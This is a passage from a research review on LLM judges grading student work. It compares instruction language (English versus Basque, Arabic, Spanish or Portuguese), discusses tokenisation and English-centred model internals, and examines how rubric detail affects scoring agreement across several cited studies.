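| Training | Tested with English instructions | Tested with translated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Translated instructions | 2.96 | 3.46 |
| English instructions | 4.42 | 5.31 |

Using English instructions in the test reduced the error by about 15% in both rows. This is better evidence for a teacher than the 0.73, since a teacher chooses a prompt and does not train a model. Training with English instructions made the errors much larger, because those models gave too many 1s and 5s. None of the four combinations produced a usable judge, since even an error of 2.96 means that scores were typically off by 1.7 points on a five-point scale. Most of the differences in correlation were marginal.

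Another weakness of the RECON scores is that they treat GPT-4o's intended scores as correct. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and then wrote an answer meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5. A correlation of 0.73 therefore measures how closely a judge's scores track GPT-4o's intended scores, which may differ from the marks an expert would give.

All the material was also written in English first and the Basque rubrics are translations, so the experiment compares original rubrics with translated ones as well as English with Basque. In a Basque school, teachers would write the rubric in Basque, and the English version would be the translation. Poor translation is unlikely to explain the whole result, because when professional translators corrected the RECON items, the judges' scores hardly changed, with a statistically significant difference in only one of 12 tests. But even a correct translation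 can make the difference between a 3 and a 4 less clear.

### Separating the instructions from the reasoning

A judge that writes out its reasoning can do so in a different language from its instructions. Anugraha and colleagues tried three combinations on a set of comparisons in 23 languages, each asking the judge to pick the better of two answers. They used GPT-4.1 to translate the instructions and rubrics, and switched the reasoning language by starting the model's reasoning with a sentence in the intended language. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%. The mR3 models are Qwen3 models that the researchers trained further on judging examples in 72 languages.

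| Judge | English instructions and reasoning | Translated instructions, English reasoning | Translated instructions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.59 | 81.98 | 75.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.42 | 87.57 | 82.54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.12 | 83.48 | 76.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.03 | 89.00 | 86.89 |
| mR3, 4B | 87.30 | 87.46 | 85.45 |
| mR3, 14B | 89.10 | 89.16 | 87.68 |

Translating the instructions and rubric lowered the small Qwen3 model's score by 2.6 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by almost nothing. The mR3 models scored very slightly higher with translated instructions, but the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Changing the reasoning language lowered scores more in every row. A teacher who switches to an all-Spanish prompt and gets worse grading might blame the instructions when the real cause is that the model has started reasoning in Spanish.

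The results differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. With French comparisons, translating the instructions barely changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy (85.2% and 85.3%), but reasoning in French lowered it to 80.6%. In Persian, its accuracy fell from 81.5% to 78.5% with translated instructions, and to 53.3%, barely better than guessing, when it also reasoned in Persian. The larger GPT-OSS-120B also lost accuracy in Arabic, falling from 89.0% to 88.0% with translated instructions and to 80.3% when it also reasoned in Arabic.

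Asking a judge to choose between two answers can also miss changes in the marks it would give. If Spanish instructions made a judge one point stricter with every answer, students would get lower marks, but the judge would still choose the same winner each time and its accuracy in this table would not change. The near-identical results for GPT-OSS-120B therefore suggest that instruction language barely affects how it ranks answers, but they don't show whether its marks would rise or fall.

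### Judges that respond in opposite ways

Mehrabi and colleagues studied scores instead of choices. They had four open models score translations, summaries, answers to questions and mathematical solutions from 1 to 5 in 27 languages, using nine prompting strategies, and collected 1.07 million scores. Most of the texts were human-written references, so high scores were usually right.

Translating the instructions, rubric and score definitions into the language of the text raised the average score that Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points. It lowered the average by 0.32 points for Aya Expanse and by 0.20 and 0.10 points for two sizes of Qwen2.5. A study that tested only one of these models could have found either that translation raises scores or that it lowers them.

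Gemma's gain of 0.83 is measured against the Zero-Shot prompt, the plainest of those in English, under which it gave unusually low scores. It gave the reference answers an average of 2.29 out of 5, although they were correct. Its scores were in line with those of the other judges under every other strategy, including those with English instructions. Most of the gain may therefore come from replacing one prompt that worked badly for Gemma, and a different English prompt would have helped too.

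Aya's loss comes almost entirely from four of the 19 languages compared: Yoruba (−2.16), Hausa (−1.56), Swahili (−1.20) and Persian (−1.19). The average change across the other 15 is zero, and Aya's scores rose slightly in Spanish and French. Native speakers checked the translated instructions for only some languages, and the paper lists French, Spanish, Catalan and Persian as verified. Bad translations could explain the losses in the three African languages but probably not the one in Persian. The larger Qwen model shows nearly the opposite pattern. Its scores fell by 0.58 points in Spanish and 0.74 in French, and hardly changed in Yoruba or Hausa.

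To check whether higher scores were also more accurate, Mehrabi and colleagues also compared the judges' scores with human quality scores for 12,565 machine translations covering 11 African languages. The table gives the rank correlations between the two.

| Judge | English instructions (Cross-Lingual) | Translated instructions (Monolingual) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.406 | 0.455 | +0.049 |
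| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.335 | 0.356 | +0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.398 | 0.414 | +0.016 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.326 | 0.219 | −0.107 |

Three of the four judges agreed with people slightly more when the instructions were in the African language, but the fourth, Aya, agreed much less. The average change is close to zero (−0.005), which would mislead anyone choosing a prompt for Aya. The gains are small but notable because the paper lists no verified instructions for any African language.

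#### Differences between the prompts

This table and the change of 0.83 are based on different English prompts. The Zero-Shot prompt has English instructions and an English rubric. The Cross-Lingual prompt adds a few lines that name the language of the text and instruct the judge to apply the same standards as for English and not to mark a text down for being in another language. The two results for Gemma therefore have different baselines and can't be combined into a single effect of translation.

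The Monolingual prompt also differs from both in more than language. The printed Catalan version calls the judge an expert instead of an evaluator and asks for one score and a short justification, without first requiring a score for each criterion.

The published averages allow a rough check on whether differences other than language affect the two prompts' results. Mehrabi and colleagues report mean agreement with people of 0.422 for Cross-Lingual and 0.366 for Monolingual across the African data and two other collections, which they describe as English-only. On the African data alone, the four judges average 0.366 and 0.361 respectively, which is almost a tie. If the overall figures weight the three collections equally, the two prompts must have averaged about 0.45 and 0.37 on the other two. Both prompts are in English when the text is, so language cannot explain that gap, and the wording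 or the missing criterion scores probably do. The check is less reliable because a caption in the paper labels one of the two collections English to German. Still, it suggests that something other than language lowered the Monolingual prompt's agreement, and that translated instructions might do better than the table shows.

#### How much depends on the judge

Mehrabi and colleagues compared the importance of judges and prompts using eta squared, the share of the total variation in scores associated with a given factor. The choice of judge accounts for 8.7% of the variation, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and the interaction between them for 5.6%.

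An interaction is the part of a prompt's effect that differs from judge to judge. Suppose translated instructions raise one judge's marks by a point and lower another's by a point. The average effect of translation is then zero, so the share for strategy is also zero and the whole effect counts as interaction. When the interaction is more than four times as large as the share for strategy, a prompt's effect depends mostly on which model is the judge.

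Most of the nine strategies keep the instructions in English, so these shares do not isolate the effect of instruction language. Gemma's unusual results with the Zero-Shot prompt also inflate the interaction. The shares vary by task as well. The choice of judge accounts for 43.8% of the variation on summaries but only 22.2% on mathematics, where the interaction accounts for 29.7%. The mathematics figures come from only eight problems per language in each dataset.

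The judges also disagreed about which strategies produced higher scores. For translations in English, French, German and Spanish, their rankings of the strategies had an average correlation of 0.46. For the languages with the least training data, the average was 0.04, so knowing which strategies raise one judge's scores in Yoruba, for example, barely helps predict which will raise another's.

#### Stability across languages

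Mehrabi and colleagues used the coefficient of variation to measure how evenly a judge scores different languages. It is the standard deviation of the languages' average scores divided by the mean of those averages. A judge with a low value can still grade badly. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for step-by-step reasoning before the score, had the lowest value at 0.036, compared with 0.122 for Cross-Lingual and 0.162 for Monolingual. But the researchers did not use chain-of-thought on translations, where average scores differed most between languages. On summaries alone, its value was 0.021, only slightly lower than Cross-Lingual's 0.030, while Monolingual was still clearly less even at 0.099.

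Of the strategies tested on translations, Trans-Eval gave the most even average scores across languages, but it had the lowest agreement with human scores, a mean of 0.321. In Trans-Eval, the judge is instructed to translate the text into English mentally and then score it, rather than being given an English translation. A prompt that described the judge as an experienced professional had the highest agreement, 0.483, and its average scores were less even across languages.

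This is possible because the coefficient of variation uses only the average for each language. A judge that gave every text a 4 would be perfectly even across languages, but its grades would not separate good texts from bad ones. Some unevenness can also be correct. If translation systems do worse in Yoruba than in Swahili, an accurate judge should give Yoruba a lower average.

An average can also look fair because opposite errors cancel out. With the Monolingual prompt, English texts scored only 0.009 points higher across the four tasks than texts in the languages with the least training data. But English scored 0.67 points higher on translations and 0.47 points lower on mathematics. Some of the gap on translations may reflect real differences in quality, but the correct mathematical solutions should have received the same score in every language.

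### Portuguese instructions for Portuguese answers

Vieira and colleagues found the clearest advantage for instructions in the language of the content. They needed a judge to score answers in a test they were building of how well models write European Portuguese. Two language experts wrote three answers of different quality to each of 240 questions and rated all 720 from 1 to 5. The researchers used two thirds of these answers to compare judge prompts in Portuguese and English, varying the number and selection of graded examples in the prompts.

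The five best setups all used Portuguese. The best one was off by 0.475 points on average, and its prompt included three example questions, each with a correct, a middling and a wrong answer. If language made no difference and the setups were independent, the top five would all use Portuguese about once in 32 times. The evidence is weaker than that because the setups all scored the same answers. The paper's text doesn't give the error for English prompts, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

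The subject matter may also have favored the Portuguese instructions. In one example, an answer that correctly explains "lágrimas de crocodilo" (crocodile tears) gets a 5. A nearly identical answer gets a 4 because it contains Brazilian forms such as "tá" and "carteira de motorista". Instructions in European Portuguese give the judge a sample of the variety it should expect, which English instructions cannot do. That sample would help much less in grading a science answer, such as an explanation of why ice floats.

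### Marking student work

None of these newer experiments used students' answers. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) is closer to classroom use, and English prompts usually worked better in that study, but its models gave hints to simulated students rather than grading their work.

The closest comparison on real scripts is still Ghazawi and Simpson's test of GPT-4, in which short Arabic and English prompts scored almost the same. That fits the small effect of translated instructions on GPT-OSS-120B, and it gives a teacher with a strong general-purpose model little reason to switch to English. But the results for Aya show that instructions in a particular language can badly affect a particular judge, so a small average effect doesn't guarantee a small effect on the model a school uses.

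The language a rubric was first written in may matter as much as the language the judge reads it in. English instructions did better in the Basque study, where the material was originally in English, while Portuguese instructions did better when experts wrote the questions and answers in Portuguese. Most schools outside the English-speaking world resemble the Portuguese case, since their questions and rubrics are in the students' own language. To separate the effect of the original language from that of the language used for marking, researchers could write half of the rubrics in English and half in Basque, translate each into the other language, and have the same judge mark the same student scripts with both versions.

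## Why the language of the instructions might change a grade

Ghazawi and Simpson credit their bilingual prompt's success to clear English instructions and to student answers left in the original Arabic. Their explanation assumes that models follow instructions best in English, that better instruction-following produces better grading, and that a model performs almost as well when the instructions and the content are in different languages. Most of the evidence on these points comes from tasks other than grading.

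### Arabic texts with Arabic and English instructions

Kmainasi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Native vs Non-Native Language Prompting*, tested three models on 11 tasks using Arabic tweets and news, such as recognising spam, hate speech and propaganda. These tasks resemble grading in that the model reads a text and picks a label from a fixed list. The researchers varied the language of the instructions and of the labels but kept the texts in Arabic. The table gives the average score (accuracy or a related measure, depending on the task) for prompts without examples. Random guessing would average 0.38.

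| Model | Arabic instructions and labels | Arabic instructions, English labels | English instructions and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Jais 13B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

All three models did better with English instructions, but GPT-4o gained only 0.02, nearly all of it on two tasks, spotting factual claims and spotting subjective sentences. Jais gained the most. Its developers built it for Arabic, but 59% of its training text was English and most of its instruction examples were translations from English.

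With Arabic prompts, Jais did no better than guessing. It often refused to answer or gave most texts the same label. On hate speech it scored 0.08 with Arabic instructions and 0.40 with English ones, where guessing would score 0.37. The pattern was the same on a second task, telling true claims from false ones. These two tasks account for more than half of Jais's average gain from English instructions. The English instructions probably got Jais to give usable replies on these tasks without making it good at them.

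*ArabicMMLU* (2024), a set of school and university exam questions, produced a similar result at about the same time. English prompts with Latin answer letters worked best for every open model in its prompt trials.

Newer models still tend to do better in English, with exceptions. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) compared matching questions in English and Arabic. Nearly every model was less accurate in Arabic, though DeepSeek-V3.2 did about equally well in both. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) tested models that call software functions, and varied the language of the user's request and the function descriptions separately. Models did better with English in both places, and the advantage was slightly larger for the user's request.

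### Following instructions and judging answers

Grading takes more than following instructions. Both teachers' requests in the ice example are easy to follow, but deciding whether "pesa menos" (weighs less) deserves a mark is hard. A model could return a number between 0 and 2, as instructed, without making that decision any better.

Clear criteria don't guarantee good judgement either. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra judge whether Arabic YouTube comments were sexist. When given the human annotators' definition of sexism, the model labelled fewer harmless comments as sexist, but it still labelled too many, including religious advice on modesty.

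Small changes to the instructions can change a grade considerably. Schneider, Schenk and Niklaus (2023), in *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers*, had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, rate answers on a scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". When they deleted a request to explain what was missing, its rating of one lecturer's model answer rose from "very bad" to "good", though its reasoning stayed mostly the same. Both versions of the prompt were in English. Translating a prompt also rewords it, so some of the apparent effect of language may come from the wording.

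### The cost of mixing languages

In the study by Kmainasi and colleagues, English instructions around Arabic texts did no harm on average. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2025) tested the opposite mixture, Arabic instructions with social-media posts machine-translated into English. The all-Arabic prompt did better in 14 comparisons, the mixed prompt did better in 12, and 14 were ties. The all-Arabic prompt was ahead by an average of 6.3 points, so most of that difference must come from a few comparisons in which the mixed prompt did much worse. Part of the gap came from replies that didn't follow the required format. Translation may explain some of the rest, because only the mixed prompt used translated posts.

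Schneider and colleagues used the same English prompt for two exams, one that 21 master's students took in English and one that 34 bachelor's students took in German. ChatGPT sometimes lowered its rating of a German answer because of grammar and spelling, but it did not do this with English answers. If the exam was meant to test knowledge of information systems, this makes the ratings less valid.

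The researchers never tried a German prompt, so their finding doesn't show that the English instructions caused the problem. The German exam also had different questions, younger students and longer answers. The researchers asked ChatGPT only how good the answer was and gave no criteria, so the prompt didn't specify whether spelling should count. ChatGPT also graded students who wrote poor English more leniently than the lecturer did. A model might penalise bad German but not bad English, whatever language the instructions were in.

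### English-centred training

The simplest explanation for an advantage of English instructions is that many models are trained mostly on English, both in the large body of text they learn from first and in the later examples of requests with good responses. If so, the advantage should shrink as a model gets more training in the other language. The mR3 judges fit that prediction, since further training removed the small loss that translated instructions had caused.

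In the study by Mehrabi and colleagues, translated instructions hurt Aya Expanse most, despite its multilingual training. They suggest that instructions in the target language may disrupt how Aya processes several languages, but they did not test this.

*Imperative Interference* (2026) translated 56 blocks of instructions from English into Mandarin, French and Spanish. It compared two models trained mainly on English with a Chinese-centred model from DeepSeek and a French-centred one from Mistral. The models did not all get worse in the same way, which the paper treats as evidence that English-centred training is not the only cause. I find this unconvincing, because models trained on different mixtures of languages ought to respond differently anyway. It would be better evidence if a Chinese-centred model did worse with good Chinese instructions than with English ones.

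### Tokenisation

A model reads text as tokens. The program that divides text into tokens, called a tokeniser, learns its vocabulary from sample texts and keeps common sequences of characters whole. If the samples contain little Arabic, few Arabic words enter the vocabulary, and the tokeniser breaks the rest into letters or small pieces. Ghazawi and Simpson give the example of مرحبا (hello), which became five tokens, while the English word needs one.

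They tested a remedy by adding Arabic words to Llama 2's vocabulary and fine-tuning the model to use them. The average input shrank from 1,532 tokens to 410, but agreement with the course director improved only slightly. If broken-up words were a major cause of bad grading, shortening the input by nearly three quarters should have helped more. The new vocabulary came from the same essay collection used for evaluation, which would favour the remedy, but the model had only a small set of essays from which to learn the new tokens, which would count against it.

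The GPT-4 trials also contradict the tokenisation explanation. The bilingual prompt, with most of its material in Arabic, matched or beat the all-English prompt on every question. If broken-up Arabic words lowered scores, the all-English prompt should have scored highest, because it contains no Arabic. Broken-up words should matter less for Spanish or German, which share the Latin alphabet with English.

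Longer inputs do cost more and take longer to process. Ghazawi and Simpson cite research in which speakers of some languages paid more than 2.5 times as much as English speakers for the same task and waited up to twice as long. Length can also affect grades indirectly when a model accepts only short inputs. Jais could take only 2,048 tokens, so in their larger tests Ghazawi and Simpson had to show it one graded example per mark instead of three.

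### English inside the model

Some researchers think that multilingual models do part of their work in a form close to English. A model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into words. A technique called the logit lens converts the output of earlier layters in the same way. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English. When the model had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, the English "flower" was the likelier word in the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the final layers. Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers represent concepts in an abstract form that is closer to English than to other languages, and don't conclude that Llama 2 first translates everything into English.

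Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found the same tendency in longer texts. When Gemma 2 wrote Mandarin, English equivalents of 71% of the words appeared in its inner layers, compared with 41% for Aya 23, a model trained on more languages. The effect was strongest for nouns and verbs. They also altered the models' internal states to push the text towards a chosen topic, which worked better when they calculated the adjustments from English sentences than from sentences in the language being written. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone provides, because it shows that the English-like states affect what the model writes.

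How English a model's internal states look depends partly on how they are measured. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same internal states. The logit lens gave the most weight to English, while a method that compares internal states with typical patterns for each language gave more weight to the language of the task. The English signal was also weaker in more multilingual models. But *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that, in mathematical reasoning across 11 languages, the models' internal progress towards an answer still broadly resembled the English pattern.

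Even a strong internal bias towards English would not show that teachers should write instructions in English. If a model turns a Spanish request into nearly the same internal form as an English one, the choice between them should hardly matter. If the conversion lost something, the model would also lose something from the pupil's Spanish answer, and English instructions would not fix that. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested whether a steady internal language is linked to performance by filling prompts with text in other languages to disturb it. A steady internal language was not always necessary for the best accuracy on translation and questions about particular countries, but none of these studies measured grades.

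### Translating the instructions and criteria

Many experiments, like the Basque one, compare an English original with a translation, which may favour English. In *A Fair Comparison without Translationese*, Enomoto, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this bias by avoiding "translationese", the unnatural wording typical of translated text. They found that the advantage of English instructions across several tasks was "not overwhelming", contrary to earlier studies.

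A fluent translation can still change a criterion. The English scale in the Arabic study calls a mark of 2 "fair". A Spanish translator could choose "aceptable", which sounds like a pass, or "regular", which suggests mediocre work. Both translations are correct, but a judge might give a 2 to different essays depending on which word the prompt uses. Karjus and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping the Estonian word for the essay genre in their English prompt.

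In the middle column of the table from Kmainasi and colleagues, only the label names are in English, which isolates this kind of change. English labels had large effects in both directions that the averages don't show. Llama's score for detecting offensive language rose from 0.49 to 0.72 when the labels changed to English, and switching the instructions as well brought no further gain. On factual claims, English labels lowered its score from 0.66 to 0.45. Researchers who translated the instructions and labels together could have mistaken these for effects of the instructions.

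When Mehrabi and colleagues translated their instructions, the scores for translated texts fell most on fluency. Fluency averaged between 3.35 and 3.67 out of 5 in every group of languages, from those with the most training data to those with the least. This similarity suggests that the drop came from something the prompts shared, such as the way they described fluency or the other differences in their wording, because bad prompt translations should have lowered scores more in the languages with little data.

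### Translating the student's answer

Translating the answer can change the mark it deserves, as with the pupil's "pesa menos". In a Spanish language exam, it would also remove the spelling and grammar the examiner wants to assess. If translation is why grades change, an all-English prompt should do worse than a bilingual one, as it did on two of the three Arabic questions. But there should be no difference between two prompts that both contain the original answer, so translation can't explain the results for Aya or Gemma.

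The damage from translation should also depend on the subject. According to *Is Translation All You Need?* (2025), translating into English can help English-centred models with standard language-processing tasks, but prompts in the original language work better for questions about culture. By analogy, an answer about why ice floats may lose less in translation than an essay on a poem.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

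Several of these causes can operate together, and simply comparing English and Spanish prompts can't tell them apart. To separate them, researchers would need to change one thing at a time while the same judge marks the same scripts.

| Comparison | Cause it tests |
|---|---|
| An English rubric translated into Spanish by a machine and by a professional | Poor translation |
| An English rubric in its original wording and after translation into Spanish and back | Changes of meaning, with no change of language |
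| Level names in English, in Spanish and replaced by digits | Terms that judges read differently |
| A Spanish answer in the original and after translation into English and back | Evidence lost from the answer |
| One open model with its standard tokeniser and with an extended one | Broken-up words |
| Two copies of a model, one trained on English instructions and one on the same instructions in several languages | English-centred training |

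Suppose the model agrees less with expert markers when it uses the machine-translated rubric than when it uses the English one. If the professional translation brings agreement back to the English level, poor translation was the cause. If agreement stays as low as before, the cause may be the model's weaker Spanish or a term with no exact equivalent. The rubric translated into Spanish and back helps to decide between those two, because the model reads English both times and any difference must come from the changed wording. However, two translations can change the rubric's meaning more than one, so this test may exaggerate the effect of wording.

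Zubiaga and colleagues compared machine and professional translation for Basque and Spanish, and found that correcting the machine translations hardly changed the scores. They used large models, including one specialised in Basque, so the translations may already have been good before correction. The same test would be more informative in Yoruba or Hausa, where Aya's scores fell furthest and nobody appears to have verified the prompts.

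A model's internal use of English is the hardest cause to test. Researchers could adjust an open model's internal states towards English or Spanish while it grades, much as Schut and colleagues did while their models wrote, and check whether the marks change. Looking for English words in the middle layers would not be enough, because estimates of how much English is there differ by method.

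## Adding a rubric to the prompt

The Arabic trials by Ghazawi and Simpson couldn't isolate the effect of the rubric. In later experiments, mostly on English essays by school pupils or language learners, researchers varied the rubric and kept more of the prompt the same. A longer rubric often raised or lowered the marks, but there is less evidence that it helped the model tell better essays from worse ones.

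### Kinds of rubric

Teachers use the word "rubric" for several kinds of guidance. The examples below show each kind for the question about why ice floats, with a bare scale for comparison.

| Guidance | In the ice example | What it adds to the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Bare scale | Grade from 0 to 2 | Nothing |
| List of criteria | Scientific accuracy, completeness | Which qualities count |
| Level descriptions | 2: correct and complete; 1: partly correct; 0: wrong or missing | How good an answer must be for each mark |
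| Points scheme | One point for "lighter than water", one for referring to density or equal volumes | Which facts earn marks in this question |

A bare scale gives the judge no guidance on whether the pupil's half-right answer, that ice weighs less than water, earns 0, 1 or 2. A list of criteria specifies what to look for but not which mark to give. Level descriptions point to 1, provided the judge identifies the answer as incomplete. Under the points scheme, the answer earns 1 because it contains one of the two points.

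*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) takes two more distinctions from education research. A holistic rubric produces one overall mark, while an analytic rubric produces one for each criterion. A general rubric can be used for many questions, while a task-specific one, such as a points scheme, applies to only one question.

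A rubric can also change what the marks measure, as requiring the word "density" would in the ice example. Huynh and colleagues worked with two published rubrics for the same American school essays. One includes a mark for conventions such as spelling and punctuation, while markers using the other are instructed to ignore them. A judge could follow one rubric perfectly and still disagree with people who had used the other. When a rubric raises agreement with human markers, it may simply be because the judge now has the criteria those markers used.

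### Long, short and no rubric on TOEFL essays

In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had four models score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an exam for learners of English. Each model scored every essay with each of three prompts. One contained the official 375-word rubric, another a 78-word summary with a line for each level, and the third only asked for a rating from 0 to 5. The experts' published ratings are only low, medium or high, so Yoshida counted a model's marks below 3 as low, 3 as medium and above 3 as high before calculating QWK.

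Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B agreed with the experts significantly more when given either the official rubric, which the experts had used, or a summary about a fifth as long than with no rubric. For Claude and Llama, agreement was less than 0.01 higher with the full rubric than with the summary, though with so many essays even a difference that small can be statistically significant. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference between the two rubrics was not significant.

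The prompt without a rubric may have had an unfair disadvantage. The printed template includes an instruction to base the rating on "the rubric below", but no rubric seems to have followed in that version. But all three prompts described the exam and its test-takers, so a model could infer a good deal about the standard. The TOEFL rubric also describes familiar qualities, such as organisation, examples and language use. A summary might lose much more if the rubric contained something a model couldn't infer, like the mark that one Arabic question reserved for arguments in favour of genetically modified fruit.

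Gemini 1.5 Flash, by contrast, agreed with the experts most without a rubric and least with the full one. Yoshida suggests that long prompts may have reduced the model's ability to reason or follow instructions. But the study also found that Gemini gave higher marks as the rubric got longer, which suggests that it graded more leniently. Under Yoshida's conversion, a 3 counts as medium and a 4 as high, so if a model starts giving 4s instead of 3s, QWK falls even if the essays stay in the same order. Moving the boundary between medium and high might therefore have restored some of the agreement.

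Even with a rubric, the models' QWK was only around 0.6, and Yoshida puts typical agreement between experts at 0.8 to 0.9.

### Trait names or full descriptions

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared short prompts with prompts that contained the full rubric. Five open models scored nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. The essays in ASAP 2.0 are by American pupils and have one overall mark, and the short prompt gave only the scale. The essays in ELLIPSE and DREsS are by learners of English and have a mark for each trait, six in ELLIPSE and three in DREsS, and the short prompts named the traits.

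The full rubric raised every model's QWK on overall marks, but on trait marks it lowered QWK in seven of the ten comparisons, raised it in two and made no difference in one. Kucia and colleagues think that long descriptions of several traits may interfere with one another, making the judge less consistent and too strict.

Their figures for their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, support only the claim about strictness. Rearranging Uto's approximation for QWK gives an estimate of the correlation between the judge's marks and human marks. The last column of the table shows this estimate for the published figures, averaged over traits where there are several.

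| Essays | Prompt | QWK | Average difference from human marks | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | Scale only | 0.53 | −0.39 | 0.62 |
| ASAP 2.0 | Full rubric | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.61 |
| ELLIPSE | Trait names | 0.32 | −0.66 | 0.51 |
| ELLIPSE | Full rubric | 0.24 | −0.83 | 0.50 |
| DREsS | Trait names | 0.41 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | Full rubric | 0.39 | −0.34 | 0.47 |

The full rubric hardly changed the estimated correlation in any collection, so it had little effect on how well Llama ranked the essays. It made Llama's marks for the ASAP essays less harsh and more widely spread, which brought them closer to the human marks. In the other two collections, Llama's marks were already harsh and the rubric made them harsher. The clearest case is cohesion in ELLIPSE, where QWK fell from 0.57 to 0.41 while the estimated correlation went from 0.58 to 0.59. Adding half a point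 to every cohesion mark would have recovered most of the lost QWK. These estimates are based on rounded averages for one model, and the other four may have behaved differently.

Part of the improvement on ASAP also came from the format of the replies. With the full rubric, the share of marks that exactly matched the human mark rose from 17.4% to 47.1%. But some of the marks given under the short prompt must have been fractions, which could never match, even though the prompt asked for whole numbers. If they had all been whole numbers, the 82.6% that didn't match would each have been wrong by at least one point, and the average error would have been at least 0.83, but it was 0.73.

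### Results with newer models

In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, presented at a conference in June 2026, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 153 psychology essays from three British universities. Each model scored every essay with 27 prompts. The prompts combined three levels of detail (no criteria, a summary of the grade boundaries or the full rubric) with three ways of describing the expected spread of marks and three ways of arriving at a mark.

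The level of detail accounted for 57% of the variation in error among Gemini's prompts (95% confidence interval: 29% to 78%). It had no significant effect for GPT or Claude. Corsi and colleagues don't report whether more detail raised or lowered Gemini's error on average, so it is unclear whether the newer Gemini also grades worse with long rubrics, as its predecessor did.

The best prompt also differed between universities. At one, the most accurate combination of model and prompt was Gemini with the full rubric, with a typical error of 5.84 marks out of 100. At another, it was Gemini with no criteria, with an error of 6.40. At the third, the best and worst results both came from prompts with the full rubric, with an error of 9.74 for GPT and 13.89 for Gemini. Giving every essay its university's average mark would have produced errors of 6.95, 7.02 and 11.44 respectively, so Gemini with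 the full rubric was less accurate at the third university than the average mark would have been. There were only about 50 essays from each university and 81 combinations to compare, so the best results were probably partly due to luck.

### Splitting the rubric into parts

A judge can receive an analytic rubric whole, or it can score one criterion at a time in separate requests. Huynh and colleagues compared the two approaches with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They measured agreement between the judge and human markers with Kendall's tau, which depends on how often the two put a pair of essays in the same order. It therefore doesn't change if the judge becomes harsher or more lenient by the same amount on every essay.

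Separate requests helped Llama, which ranked the essays significantly better on 11 of 13 traits and significantly worse on none. GPT-4o did better on six traits and worse on four. The benefit was much larger when the judges checked whether other models' outputs had followed instructions. GPT-4o's tau rose from 0.17 to 0.46 when it answered each yes-or-no question separately. It leaned heavily towards "yes" when it answered them all together.

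Huynh and colleagues also added more background and three graded examples to the separate requests. With these additions, GPT-4o ranked the essays significantly better on all 13 traits, but Llama improved on only two and got worse on three. Because the background and the examples were added together, we can't tell which of them helped GPT-4o.

Al Mandhari and colleagues combined even more changes in their study of Arabic essays. Their simplest prompt named seven traits, with a short question about each. Their most detailed prompt dealt with one trait at a time, added more questions and three graded examples, and asked for reasons. For two Arabic-centred models, the detailed prompt raised QWK on the total score from 0.01 to 0.28 (Fanar) and from 0.04 to 0.26 (ALLaM). They report consistent gains across all models, but Qwen1.5 did slightly worse with the detailed prompt, and Jais and Llama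 2 produced no usable scores.

The longer guide for each trait contained questions such as whether the essay had spelling errors, but did not describe what separates a 3 from a 4. Since the simplest prompt already listed the traits, the examples or the separate requests may have helped more than the rubric did. Even the best result was far below the 0.72 that Al Mandhari and colleagues cite for agreement between human markers.

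*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, compared splitting a rubric with other ways of grading pupils' essays and biology answers written by a language model. The first design put the whole rubric in the prompt and asked for one score. In the second, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, and in the third, it broke the rubric into weighted criteria. In the fourth, used only for the biology answers, the judge checked each required item separately; experts had listed between 1 and 22 items per question. The fifth adjusted the prompt automatically using artificial examples and often did much worse. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the scale.

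| Judge | Essays: whole rubric | Essays: rewritten rubric | Essays: weighted criteria | Biology: whole rubric | Biology: item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 12.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 12.8 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 26.3 | 15.5 |

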